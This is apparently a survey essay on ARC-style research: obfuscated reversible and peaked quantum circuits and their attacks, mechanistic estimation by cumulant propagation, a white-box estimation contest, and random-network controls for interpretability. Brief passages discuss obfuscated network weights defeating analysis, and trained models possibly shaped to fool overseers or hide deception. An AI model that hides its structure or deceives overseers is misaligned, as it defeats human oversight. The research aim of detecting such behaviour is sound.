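On 64 wires there are about two million possible gates, so log₂ G is about 21. A permutation with a 1,000-gate circuit can then also be computed by more than 2^2,000,000 circuits of 200,000 gates. In thermal equilibrium, all of these would be equally likely, and the circuit would reveal nothing about its origin except its size and function.

In this picture, sections of a circuit are like neighbouring containers of gas. Rewriting first randomises each section separately. Rewriting across the boundary then lets gates and complexity flow between them until both sides have the same average. The picture also predicts that typical random circuits can be shortened by a constant fraction. The bounty result is consistent with this, since the attack produced a circuit much shorter than the original, but a single circuit is weak evidence.

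A gas reaches equilibrium because it can get from any arrangement to any other. Rewriting probably doesn't connect all circuits in this way, for the reason involving NP and coNP. If it doesn't, the thermodynamic argument holds only within separate regions of circuits that can be rewritten into one another. Obfuscation would still work if no efficient observer could tell which region a circuit comes from.

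### Peaked quantum circuits

The same idea has been tested more publicly on quantum computers. If a random circuit on 56 qubits starts from all zeros, a typical output string has a probability of around 10^−17. A peaked circuit looks random but gives one string a much larger probability, such as 10%. In 2024 Aaronson and Zhang proposed such circuits as a way to prove that a quantum computer can do something a classical one cannot. Whoever builds the circuit knows the most likely string and can check the answer immediately, whereas checking the output of an ordinary random circuit takes exponential time.

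One way to make a peaked circuit, which outputs one string far more often than the others, is to put a trainable circuit after a random one and adjust its gates until such a string appears. This requires simulating the whole circuit on a classical computer, so the method only works for circuits that are easy to simulate classically. In *Heuristic Quantum Advantage with Peaked Circuits*, Gharibyan, Mullath and colleagues (2025) avoided this limit by training only a shallow peaked circuit and inserting a deep circuit followed by its inverse. The inserted circuits cancel, so the most likely string stays the same.

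To hide the insertion, they replaced patches of the circuit with trained substitutes and scattered qubit swaps throughout. Some substitutes used the same gates at different angles, and others used different gates. The substitutes could be slightly inexact, which helps because it leaves no exact cancellation for an attacker to find.

They ran the circuits on Quantinuum's H2, a trapped-ion processor. The best classical methods they tried stopped working at about 700 two-qubit gates, and they estimated that the largest circuit would take years on one of the world's fastest supercomputers. Less than six months later, Kremer and Dupuis found the hidden string of the 1,917-gate circuit in just over an hour on a single graphics processor (*Efficient Classical Simulation of Heuristic Peaked Quantum Circuits*, 2026).

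| Method | Two-qubit gates | Time | Runs or samples giving the hidden string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantinuum H2 | 1,917 | under 2 hours | 17 of 2,000 |
| Quantinuum H2 | 2,044 | under 2 hours | 5 of 1,000 |
| Classical methods tried by Gharibyan and colleagues | about 700 | up to 10 hours | not applicable |
| Classical attack by Kremer and Dupuis | 1,917 | 68 minutes | about 110 of 1,000 |

The attack starts in the middle of the circuit and works outwards, absorbing gates from both sides into a chain of small tables, one for each qubit. The two halves are nearly inverses, so their gates mostly cancel and the tables stay small. The designers had tried this, but the hidden swaps made the tables grow uncontrollably. Kremer and Dupuis added a step that removes the swaps without requiring knowledge of which ones the designers used. Whenever the chain exceeds about a million numbers, the program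 tries exchanging neighbouring qubits and keeps each exchange that makes the chain smaller.

This works only for circuits with a mirror. The exchanges would not help on a random circuit, and the program would stall. Kremer and Dupuis conclude that disguising the mirror better would not remove the weakness, because the mirror that creates the peak also makes the circuit easy to simulate. They suggest using circuits whose peak encodes the solution to a hard problem instead, as in Shor's factoring algorithm.

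General hardness results did not protect these circuits. Gharibyan and co-authors had proved that deciding whether a circuit is peaked, when neither the input nor the output string is known, is among the hardest problems whose "yes" answers have short classical proofs that a quantum computer can check. Like Jordan's theorem, this result concerns the worst case. *Complexity and hardness of random peaked circuits* (2025) comes closer to typical cases, giving analytical evidence that estimating the peak of a random peaked circuit is hard for classical computers. But *Classical Verification of Quantum Advantage via Clifford Obfuscation* (2026) still calls it largely unknown whether such circuits can be built efficiently and kept hard.

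Gheorghiu's group noticed that designers keep proposing ways to hide a circuit's structure and others soon uncover it. In October 2026, the group tried to replace these methods with one that provably hides the structure. In their protocol, a classical verifier secretly chooses between a circuit that does nothing and one that flips the first qubit, then obfuscates the chosen circuit. The quantum computer runs the obfuscated circuit and reports whether the qubit flipped.

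A classical computer should fail because success would make quantum computers no more powerful than classical ones for yes-or-no problems. For any yes-or-no question that a quantum computer can answer efficiently, one can build a circuit that computes the answer, flips the first qubit if the answer is "yes", and then undoes the computation. This circuit is equivalent to a flip if the answer is "yes" and to doing nothing if it is "no", so its obfuscated version looks like an obfuscated flip or an obfuscated do-nothing circuit. A classical program that could tell those two apart could therefore answer every such question.

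The proof needs an indistinguishability obfuscator for quantum circuits, which nobody has built from standard assumptions. Gheorghiu and colleagues adapt local mixing to quantum circuits as a possible way to build one, but leave open which replacements would be secure.

### An explanation that exists but cannot be found

The person who rewrote a circuit can always explain why it does nothing by giving the original mirror circuit and the list of replacements. A verifier that receives these as advice can check every step. Local mixing is therefore less of a threat to ARC's no-coincidence conjecture than obfuscation in general. If the original circuit has property P for an obvious reason, that reason and the list of replacements together explain why the rewritten circuit has P.

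The list may be long, because the proposed scheme uses about n times as many kneading steps as there are gates in the final circuit, whereas ARC suspects that advice never needs to be much longer than the circuit's description. But if the replacements came from a pseudorandom generator, the advice can be very short, because it needs to contain only the original circuit and the generator's seed. The verifier can then repeat the rewriting and compare the result with the final circuit.

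Indistinguishability obfuscation would make it infeasible to find an explanation without help. Suppose an efficient program could certify at least half of all obfuscated versions of a plain row of cancelling pairs, and never certified a circuit that changes some input. We could then obfuscate any circuit of the same size and give it to the program. If the circuit does nothing, the program can't distinguish its obfuscated version from those of the cancelling pairs, so it certifies it at least about half the time. If the circuit changes some input, the program never certifies it. Repeating this a few times would solve Jordan's problem efficiently, and with it every problem in NP.

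So if secure obfuscation exists and NP problems are hard for randomised algorithms, no efficient program can reliably certify even the most trivial behaviour of an obfuscated circuit, though whoever obfuscated it may have a proof. The argument applies only to programs that never make a mistake. A program that guesses from a few random inputs will usually be right about circuits that do nothing, but it will wrongly accept the decoys.

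A test of explanation methods should therefore score whether a method can express an explanation separately from whether it can find one. A method that fails even when given the rewriting history lacks a language for expressing the reason. Without the history, the search may simply be too hard, and no method should lose marks for that if the obfuscation is secure. The test can also give partial help, such as the position of the mirror's centre or the last thousand replacements, and measure how much of it a method needs. Kremer and Dupuis needed only to know that there was a mirror.

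In the worst case, a neural network's weights could be so obfuscated that no analysis of the finished network would work. This is one reason ARC plans to watch networks during training.

### Hardness that rests on failed attacks

Nobody has proved that any of these disguises is secure. Gharibyan and co-authors compared theirs with the hash functions SHA-1 and SHA-2, which also haven't been proved hard to reverse but have gained trust because attempts to reverse them keep failing. By contrast, the peaked circuits were broken in less than six months and the bounty circuit in less than three. According to Canetti's paper, commercial obfuscation tools have always been broken eventually, and explicit attacks broke many early candidates for indistinguishability obfuscation.

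Any claim that a test case is hard should therefore include the date, which attacks had failed by then, and how much computing they used. A new attack can make a hard case easy, but the answer key remains valid because whoever planted the structure still knows what it is.

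## Estimating what a random instance does without running it

To recognize a planted circuit as unusual, we need a prediction of what an ordinary circuit would do. For reversible circuits, the uniformly random permutation gives that prediction, but most computations have no such reference. ARC therefore works first on random instances with nothing planted in them, and looks for algorithms that predict each instance's average behaviour from its description.

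### The matching sampling principle

Let M(c, x) be the output of a computation, where c specifies the instance, such as a gate list or a network's weights, and x is a random input. The goal is to estimate μ(c), the average of M(c, x) over x. The obvious method is sampling, where we run the computation on N random inputs and average the outputs. Its expected squared error is the variance of M(c, x) divided by N.

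In 2025 ARC proposed the matching sampling principle. It conjectures that for every architecture, or family of computations of the same form, some "mechanistic" estimator G does at least as well as sampling at the same cost. With ε² = 1/N, G may take time proportional to N runs of M, and it must satisfy

E_c[(G(c, ε) − μ(c))²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x M(c, x)].

The left side is the mean squared error over instances, so G can be badly wrong on some instances if they are rare enough.

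The full principle also covers computations with parameters θ that are not random, such as trained weights. G then receives advice about θ that is at most a constant factor longer than θ. If there were only one number to estimate, the advice could contain it, so the principle requires good estimates on average over many random settings c, which the advice cannot depend on. In another version, an algorithm must produce the advice while observing the training, in about the time that training takes. When the whole instance is random, there is no θ, so G receives no advice.

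ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule applies to parts of a computation as well as the whole. For example, if two neurons are correlated on 100 sampled inputs, a mechanistic estimator may not assume they are correlated on other inputs.

ARC illustrates the rule with the Liouville function λ(i), which is 1 if i has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose we want the average of λ over the numbers from 1 to 2^30 but can factor only 1,000 of them, and their λ values add up to 40. Sampling estimates the average as 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimator can start from the presumption that λ is equally often 1 and −1, with no correlation between different numbers. It then uses the 1,000 known values and counts every other value as 0, which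 gives 40/2^30, or about 0.00000004.

If the presumption is right, the true average is typically around 2^−15, or 0.00003, while the sampling error is around 0.03, a thousand times larger. The estimator may even choose its 1,000 numbers at random, as long as it does not treat them as representative.

ARC, writing before November 2026, called the lack of correlation unproven but said it would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude have since proved. The hypothesis implies that the average over the first N numbers shrinks almost as fast as 1/√N, which is enough here, but not that the individual values are uncorrelated.

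### A constant guess for a deep reversible circuit

A random reversible circuit on 3n wires has K = 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros. Without running the circuit, we can guess that the first output bit is 1 for half of these inputs. If the K output bits behave like independent coin tosses, the true fraction typically differs from 1/2 by about 1/(2√K) = 2^−(n+1). Sampling N of the inputs at random gives an estimate with a standard error of about 1/(2√N), so guessing 1/2 is more accurate than sampling until N reaches about 2^(2n). For n = 16, the guess is typically off by about 0.0000076, and sampling needs about 4.3 billion runs to match it.

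Running some of the inputs improves the guess. If the estimator runs m of the K inputs and counts 1/2 for each of the others, its mean squared error is (1 − m/K)/(4K). The average over m inputs sampled without repeats has a mean squared error of (1 − m/K)/(4m), which is K/m times larger. The two errors are equal only when m = K, where both are zero.

The mean squared error involves only pairs of inputs, so approximate 2-wise independence is enough if its error is well below 1/K. The mixing theorem of Chen and colleagues guarantees this for circuits of about n² gates, up to logarithmic factors, so the estimate doesn't depend on the Gowers conjecture. The theorem also limits how common structured circuits can be. If one circuit in K always gave 0 on these inputs, they would double the mean squared error.

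The advantage over sampling is even clearer for rare events. For n = 16, a typical circuit sends 65,536 of the 4.3 billion inputs that end in 16 zeros to outputs that also end in 16 zeros, give or take 256. Guessing a frequency of 2^−16 is therefore accurate to about 0.4%. A million random runs would produce only about 15 such cases, so the frequency estimated from them would have an uncertainty of about 26%.

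For deep circuits, the estimator can give the same answer every time without reading the gates. These circuits provide a baseline for spotting anomalies, but studying them can't show us how to extract an estimate from a gate list. Learning that requires circuits whose true answers vary enough between instances that sampling with a realistic amount of compute is more accurate than a constant guess.

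Shallower circuits do meet this condition. After two layers, an output bit depends on at most nine input bits, so 512 runs give the exact answer. After ten layers, there are usually far too many input settings to check, but the fraction has not settled at 1/2. Each layer of random gates multiplies the average squared deviation from 1/2 by roughly 3/7. In a wide circuit, the fraction is still typically about 0.6 percentage points from 1/2 after ten layers. About 7,200 random runs are as accurate as the constant guess of 1/2, and more runs are more accurate. To match the accuracy of these larger samples, a mechanistic estimator would have to use the gates to calculate the deviation.

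### Products of random factors

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports estimators for several families in which answers vary in this way. One problem is to estimate, given k random directions in n-dimensional space, how often a random point lies on the positive side of all of them. This is also the probability that all k neurons in one layer of a neural network are active.

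If the k conditions were independent, the probability that all of them hold would be 2^−k. But two random directions are rarely perpendicular. In 100 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.1 in size. A cosine of 0.1 makes the probability for k = 2 26.6% instead of 25%. We can calculate this figure directly from the angle, whereas sampling needs about 770 points before its standard error is as small as the 1.6-point difference.

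No such simple formula exists for more directions, so ARC's algorithm handles them one at a time. It keeps a polynomial that approximates the product of the conditions so far, multiplies it by the next condition, and replaces the result with the closest polynomial of some low degree d. A polynomial of degree d in n variables has roughly n^d coefficients, and ARC chooses the largest d for which n^d is at most the number of samples in the sampling estimate that the algorithm is compared with. For 100 dimensions and 10,000 samples, d is 2.

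ARC calls this pattern deduction and projection. Deduction is an exact step, and projection is a simplification that keeps the calculation from growing. The best simplification depends on the later factors. The algorithm has not yet processed them, but their distribution is known, so one can calculate which features of the current function will typically affect the final average most. The algorithm keeps those features, and the most influential feature it drops determines the largest possible error.

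The same approach estimates the number of solutions to random 3-SAT formulas. As with directions in space, it roughly matches sampling up to logarithmic factors. Results for permanents were mixed. If each matrix entry is randomly 1 or −1, the permanent is a sum of n! uncorrelated products, so guessing zero is hard to beat, for the same reason that guessing 1/2 works for a deep reversible circuit. If the entries are random 0s and 1s, the products are correlated, and ARC's estimator is further behind sampling.

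### Cumulant propagation

The most developed result is for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a basic type of neural network. Each layer multiplies a list of n numbers by a matrix of weights, then applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that takes the weights of a particular MLP and estimates its average output over Gaussian inputs. The weights are drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with variance 2/n.

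The algorithm tracks cumulants, which are numbers that summarise a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the third-order ones measure skewness and three-way dependence. In a Gaussian distribution every cumulant above the second order is zero, so the higher orders act as corrections to a Gaussian approximation. The algorithm tracks cumulants up to some order K:

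1. Start with the inputs, whose means are 0 and whose covariance matrix is the identity. All higher cumulants are zero.
2. Multiply by the weights W. This step is exact: the means are multiplied by W, a covariance matrix C becomes WCWᵀ, and a third-order cumulant takes three copies of W.
3. Apply the ReLU. The algorithm expands the function in Hermite polynomials, a series suited to a Gaussian with the neuron's current mean and variance. A formula then gives the new cumulants in terms of the old ones, and the algorithm leaves out the smaller terms.
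4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each hidden layer, apply the final weights, and return the means.

A tiny network shows where errors come from. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden neurons, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂). It subtracts the second neuron from the first and applies the ReLU again. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are exactly Gaussian with variance 2, so each hidden neuron has a mean of 0.564 and a variance of 0.682. Their difference has mean 0 and variance 1.363. If the difference were Gaussian, the network's average output would be 0.466.

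The true average is 0.399. The difference between the two hidden neurons is not Gaussian, since both are 0 a quarter of the time. Correcting for its fourth cumulant lowers the estimate to 0.442, which is better but still poor. In a wide network, each neuron sums hundreds of terms and is much closer to Gaussian, so the corrections work far better.

Simply cutting off the formula at order K does not work. The covariance between two different neurons is typically about 1/√n, so its higher powers soon become negligible, but a neuron's variance doesn't shrink with n. Wu and colleagues therefore separately treat cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once, by expanding powers of the ReLU as well as the ReLU itself. For odd K, they also track a single number that summarises the next order. When they removed these two changes, the error stopped falling as networks became wider.

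### What the theorem and the experiments show

With these changes, the mean squared error falls as 1/n^K. The full table of K-th order cumulants has n^K entries, but when K is at least 3, the algorithm can store it as products of smaller tables and run about n times faster. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers, this version reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n/ε², if ε² is at most of order 1/n² and at least some inverse power of n. Sampling takes time of order n²/ε² to reach the same error.

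The theorem covers networks with polynomial activation functions rather than ReLUs, although Wu and colleagues expect it to extend to other activation functions. It also gives no guarantee at any particular width. They therefore tested ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and from 2 to 12 hidden layers, using K from 1 to 4. They ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs to get reference answers.

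At width 256, with the same number of arithmetic operations, the faster version beat sampling's error by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and around 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers and K = 4, it did worse than sampling. Using more cumulants could also make the estimate worse in narrow networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the algorithm often took longer to run than sampling, even though it used fewer operations, because nobody had optimised the code for the hardware.

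The advantage was larger for low probabilities. Wu and colleagues estimated how often a neuron in the last hidden layer exceeded a high threshold, in networks with four hidden layers and width 256. Using as much compute as about 5,700 samples, third-order propagation estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. That many samples would almost always contain no such events. ARC cares most about this use, since an AI system's most dangerous behaviour may be too rare to turn up in tests.

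Depth is the main weakness. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times (L/n)^K for L hidden layers. If the error grows at that rate and K = 3, it is 512 times larger at 32 layers than at 4. In *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*, a contestant in the competition described below compared another sampling-free estimator with sampling. The table gives the estimator's squared error divided by that of sampling, so the estimator is more accurate where the figure is below 1.

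| Layers | Width 64 | Width 256 | Width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 3.24 | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| 48 | 2.42 | 1.07 | 0.78 |

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026 ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd announced a public contest to improve on these algorithms. Contestants wrote programs that read the weights of a random ReLU network and estimate the average output of each neuron in the last layer. AIcrowd scored each entry by multiplying its mean squared error by the share of the computing budget it used, with a minimum share so that an entry could not win just by using very little compute. The rules allowed any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best ones to be mechanistic.

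In Phase 1, however, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The networks had 32 layers of width 256. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's survey of the published entries, reports that the gain from third-order cumulant propagation fell from a factor of 46 at four layers to 1.3 at 32, and that a fourth-order run exhausted 122 gigabytes of memory. With weights of this size, an error in a layer's mean stays the same size as it passes through the network, so the errors of all 32 layers accumulate.

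One successful entry falls between sampling and mechanistic estimation. skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, ran every network on the same 66,048 evenly spread directions and scored 4.2 times better than plain sampling. Directions are enough because doubling the input of such a network doubles its output. The method uses no randomness, and it would be exact if the network's output were a polynomial of degree five or less in the direction. But it assumes that the network behaves similarly on untested directions, and ARC's rule forbids that assumption.

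The leading entries in Phase 1 had errors roughly a hundred times smaller than the best published ones, and their makers had not explained them when the census appeared. According to the census, it is hard at that accuracy to tell whether an entry estimates the true average well or matches the random noise in the reference answers.

For Phase 2, which closed on 17 October, the organisers switched to 16 layers of width 1,024 to make cumulant methods more competitive. This makes the ratio L/n 1/64, the same as for four layers of width 256, where those methods had done well, and they did well again. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo describes an entry that ranked about tenth in September and scored roughly 200 times better than sampling. It tracks third-order cumulants and approximates some of the fourth-order ones. The algorithm of Wu and colleagues would have needed 3.7 times the computing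 budget, so 504aldo compressed the contributions from earlier layers. Keeping only the four most recent contributions made the error almost 50 times larger.

The AI model Claude wrote all of this entry's code under 504aldo's direction. The entry also uses a table of 16 constants fitted to eight example networks. These constants are safe to use on new networks from the same distribution, but using them means extrapolating from cases already seen, and ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* say ARC is less interested in methods that rely heavily on finely tuned constants. The entries at the top of the September leaderboard used less compute and were more accurate, and 504aldo could not work out how. Those rankings were provisional, because the final ones depend on a rerun with networks no contestant has seen.

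### When the estimate is wrong

Suppose a reversible circuit conserves the parity of some set of its last n wires. On every input that ends in n zeros, the XOR of the output bits on that set of wires is 0. A mechanistic estimator that treats the circuit as random estimates that the XOR is 1 on half of these inputs. After 40 runs that all give 0, sampling correctly estimates this fraction as 0. The mechanistic estimator must still count 1/2 for every input it has not run, so its estimate barely changes.

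If an estimator does worse than sampling even with its advice, ARC would infer that the advice left out some of the structure, because by the no-coincidence principle such a large discrepancy must have a reason. Here the advice left out the list of wires in the set. If each gate preserves the parity of those wires, an estimator with the list can determine that the frequency is exactly 0 without running the circuit.

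This inference works only where the estimator is reliable on ordinary instances. Cumulant propagation fails on random networks with 32 layers of width 256, which contain no special structure, so its failure there shows only that the approximation is too crude. Even where an estimator usually works, we need to know how much its errors vary. In the contestant's comparison of widths and depths, the worst network's squared error under plain sampling was 10 to 22 times the median, so one poor estimate is weak evidence.

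A circuit's average can also be unusual because of how the circuit was selected. If someone searches a trillion random circuits for the one whose average is furthest from 1/2, that average will be about seven standard deviations away because of the search, not because of anything in the gate list. ARC accepts advice that reports such a search, even though the estimator cannot verify it. If the estimator had to verify its advice, ARC would allow it more time, by a factor equal to the length of the instance's description.

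For a network, the advice might name particular high-order cumulants that have become too large to ignore. ARC has also considered advice in the form of compression. If structure makes an instance easier to describe, a shorter description might show that the instance is a typical draw from some more elaborate distribution, and an estimator designed for that distribution would then work. ARC doubts that the idea works exactly as stated. For instance, a network might begin by applying a one-way function to its own weights, and then the function's output, rather than the weights, may need compressing.

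Random recurrent networks would be a harder test. They apply the same weights repeatedly, and with suitable weights they can carry out any computation. ARC thinks interesting structure is far more likely to arise by chance in them than in random MLPs. Under the principle, an estimator for these random instances must work without advice, so it would probably have to search for the structure itself. ARC has no such estimator yet, and thinks finding one could be major progress towards the general case.

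## How trained networks differ from random circuits

The gates of a random circuit are chosen independently of one another, but each weight in a trained network depends on the training data and on all the other weights. This dependence comes from gradient descent, which measures the network's errors on some data, changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces them, and repeats this many thousands of times.

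Cumulant propagation saves time by leaving out high-order cumulants, which are usually small. ARC does not expect it to work even when gradient descent has changed only one layer, since the largest cumulants may then be high-order ones. ARC has made partial progress on networks with a very wide hidden layer and a trained second layer. A polynomial approximates such a network well up to the final activation, and the polynomial's coefficients fit into the advice. The cumulants of the output are then infinite sums built from those coefficients. In 2025 ARC was still looking for an efficient way to compute these sums.

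Training also limits what a network can compute. Suppose someone trains a network on input-output examples from a deep random reversible circuit. Training is an efficient algorithm that only queries the circuit, so if the Gowers conjecture is true, the network will do at most negligibly better than chance on new inputs. More generally, a network can't learn a pseudorandom permutation from data. This limit applies only to typical behaviour, and a trained network may still do something on rare inputs that no realistic number of examples would reveal.

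### Nearby inputs, lost information and spare parts

Flipping one input bit of a deep random reversible circuit changes about half the output bits. In random ReLU networks like those of Wu and colleagues, differences shrink instead. If two inputs are at an angle θ and the layers are very wide, one layer changes the cosine of the angle from cos θ to

cos θ + (sin θ − θ cos θ)/π.

The added term is never negative, so the two directions can only move closer together. For two perpendicular inputs, the cosine is 0.32 after one layer, 0.87 after 10 and 0.97 after 32. A deep random network's outputs therefore point in almost the same direction for any input, though their lengths can differ.

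Trained networks lie somewhere in between. A network that recognises cats must give the same answer for many different pictures, so it has to discard most of the information in each one while keeping whatever distinguishes cats from dogs. Some small differences affect the output far more than they should, and attackers can often find a tiny change to a picture that flips the answer.

Reversible circuits never lose information, so an error in any one gate reaches the output for some inputs. In a trained network, a change in an early layer may disappear before the last layer, and many inputs could produce the same output.

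Removing part of a trained network sometimes changes almost nothing, because other parts compensate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats this as a case of overdetermination, in which several pathways are each sufficient for the same behaviour. If disabling one pathway has no effect, the network may still use it. Several incompatible explanations may also pass the same test, and the paper recommends more targeted interventions to distinguish between them.

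Continuous weights have an advantage over gates because researchers can calculate how an estimate of a network's behaviour would respond to a small change in each weight. Gates such as the Toffoli gate can't be changed by small amounts. Wu and colleagues used such calculations to train a network to imitate a random network of a different width, using their sample-free algorithm to produce the estimates. ARC would like to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and adjust its weights in the same way until the estimate is acceptably low.

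### Inputs that come from the world

Researchers studying a circuit can choose the uniform distribution over inputs, but the relevant distribution for a language model is whatever people will ask it, which nobody can write down. They have to measure it, because the weights don't determine how often people want homework help rather than relationship advice.

ARC lets its estimators use samples to learn about the inputs but not about the network. Its reasoning is that gradient descent has shaped the network's weights to look good to us, and perhaps to fool us, while nothing has shaped the outside world for that purpose.

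Even here, calculating a frequency can take fewer samples than counting. Suppose x follows a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 and a mean that is 0 but unknown to us, and we want to know how often x exceeds 3. The true frequency is about 1 in 740. We could count such cases in a sample, or use the sample to estimate the mean and calculate the frequency from that. Counting needs about 69 times as many samples for the same accuracy. But the calculation depends on the distribution being Gaussian, and a modest departure from that could make it badly wrong about rare values. ARC says it has spent very little time on this part of its plan.

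### A no-coincidence conjecture for transformers

One input is enough to show that a circuit violates property P. What is surprising about a trained language model is an average, its low loss. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In an online discussion of ARC's conjecture, one commenter sketched a version for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. It starts with a computable process that generates random text with much lower entropy than uniformly random text. The conjecture is that some efficient, deterministic verifier meets two conditions:

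- For every transformer with low average loss on this text, some advice of polynomial length makes the verifier accept.
- For 99% of random transformers, no advice makes it accept.

Sampling almost works as a verifier if the advice helps choose the inputs. The commenter argued that the verifier can't ignore the advice and try a few inputs, because a bad result on a few inputs doesn't prove that the average is bad. Suppose each text is generated from a string of random bits. The verifier has a long list of random strings built in, and the advice is one more string, which the verifier XORs with each string on the list before generating the texts. Averaged over all possible advice, the loss on these texts equals the true average loss, so if the true average is low, at least one advice string gives a low result. If the true average is clearly higher, as it should be for a random transformer,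 a long enough list makes it extremely unlikely that any advice gives a low result.

Apart from technicalities, such as where the fixed list comes from, this verifier meets both conditions without explaining anything. The same method fails for property P because violations are far too rare to show up in a list of samples. A useful conjecture about networks would have to be about something that sampling cannot settle, such as a very low probability of catastrophe.

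Counting bits shows that a trained network's low loss is far too unlikely to be luck. Take a network with a billion 16-bit weights, trained on 20 billion tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Encoding a token takes 15.6 bits if every token is treated as equally likely. If the network's predictions reduce this to 5 bits, they save about 212 billion bits over the whole text, while the weights contain only 16 billion. On uniformly random text, a given setting of the weights saves S bits with probability at most 2^−S. The chance that any of the 2^(16 billion) settings would save 212 billion bits on such text is therefore at most 2^−(196 billion). The network must have learned regularities in the text, since its weights could not store the text word for word.

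But many of those regularities are just facts. GPT-2, an early language model, predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because of a US presidential election, but its weights encode only that the second word tends to follow the first. Such a fact takes few bits to store and saves bits in prediction whenever the name appears. A full explanation of low loss might consist mostly of such memorised facts, with little about how the network works.

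If the explanation may take these facts for granted, there must be some limit on what counts as a fact. Otherwise, someone could declare it a fact that the model behaves well whenever a prompt asks it to, which would hide the kind of deception that safety researchers are looking for. ARC proposes to prefer the simplest possible facts about the data and calculate the network's behaviour from them. A claim that the model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so it would not qualify. ARC now thinks an explanation should also derive how much a chess network's chances fall when it loses its queen, because that is a matter of computation. This limit seems sensible, but ARC has not yet tested it.

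### Random networks as controls

Several popular methods for explaining what goes on inside neural networks produce plausible explanations even for networks whose weights are random. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects such results and compares them to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found areas of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures.

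In one demonstration from the paper, a language model with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and a simple classifier was trained on the model's internal activity. The classifier could tell positive from negative reviews to some extent. The model had learned nothing, but its internal activity still carried information about which words were in each sentence.

The paper recommends running the same analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights, and counting only what goes beyond that result. The random network is the reference, as the uniformly random permutation is for circuits. Randomising a single block of layers can also show whether a finding depends on that block. Comparing against a random network removes some false discoveries, but it can show only that a finding depends on training, and the explanation may still be wrong.

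The most thorough tests of this kind have been done on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to a concept. To check, they have a language model describe a feature from texts in which it is active, then test whether the description predicts where else it is active.

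In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained such autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with several random versions, including one that replaced each table of weights with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. The scores of the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model and differed more for the smallest models. In a further control that gave every occurrence of a word a fresh random code, the scores fell almost to chance.

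That control suggests that random transformers score well because the same word still enters with the same code each time, and random layers largely preserve that pattern. One feature in an untrained model was active on the word "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches, shoes or medical simulators. Such a feature is easy to describe, but it doesn't reflect any learned computation. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words than those in earlier layers, but this did not happen in random models. The usual scores don't detect this difference. The result may also be specific to language. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess, where autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones.

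Repeating the analysis separates trained networks from random ones better. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random starting point. About 52% of the features recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% recurred in hardly any. When they used a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of recurring features fell sharply, even though the automatic descriptions could still score well. In the trained model, removing the recurring features damaged predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

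Gerasimov and colleagues found that features that don't recur across runs still lie in much the same low-dimensional region. These features aren't necessarily noise, since each run may just be dividing up that region differently. This is a problem for using the features as the parts of an explanation, because there may be no single correct set.

Researchers can also randomize the tool instead of the model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed some of an autoencoder's weights at random values, or kept them close to those values, and trained the rest. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 in a test of editing the model's knowledge, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72.

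The same researchers also ran a test with a known answer, much like planting structure in a circuit. They made artificial activity out of 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others, and tested whether four types of autoencoder could recover them. All four reproduced about 71% of the variance, which would have looked like success on a real model, where nobody knows the true features. But three of them found only 7–9% of the features, nearly all among the most frequent, and the fourth found 43%.

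### Networks that learn a pseudorandom generator

Randomness can also be what a network has to learn. A linear congruential generator produces numbers by repeatedly multiplying its current state by a constant, adding another constant and taking the remainder after division by a modulus. A permuted congruential generator hides this state by shifting, XORing, rotating and dropping bits before each output. Programmers use both generators for simulations, but neither is as secure as a cryptographic cipher.

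In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2026) trained transformers of up to 50 million parameters to continue pseudorandom number sequences. The models succeeded on unseen sequences with moduli up to 2^22, on tasks beyond the published classical attacks. They could predict the sequence even when each output was a single bit, and one model could learn several types of generator together.

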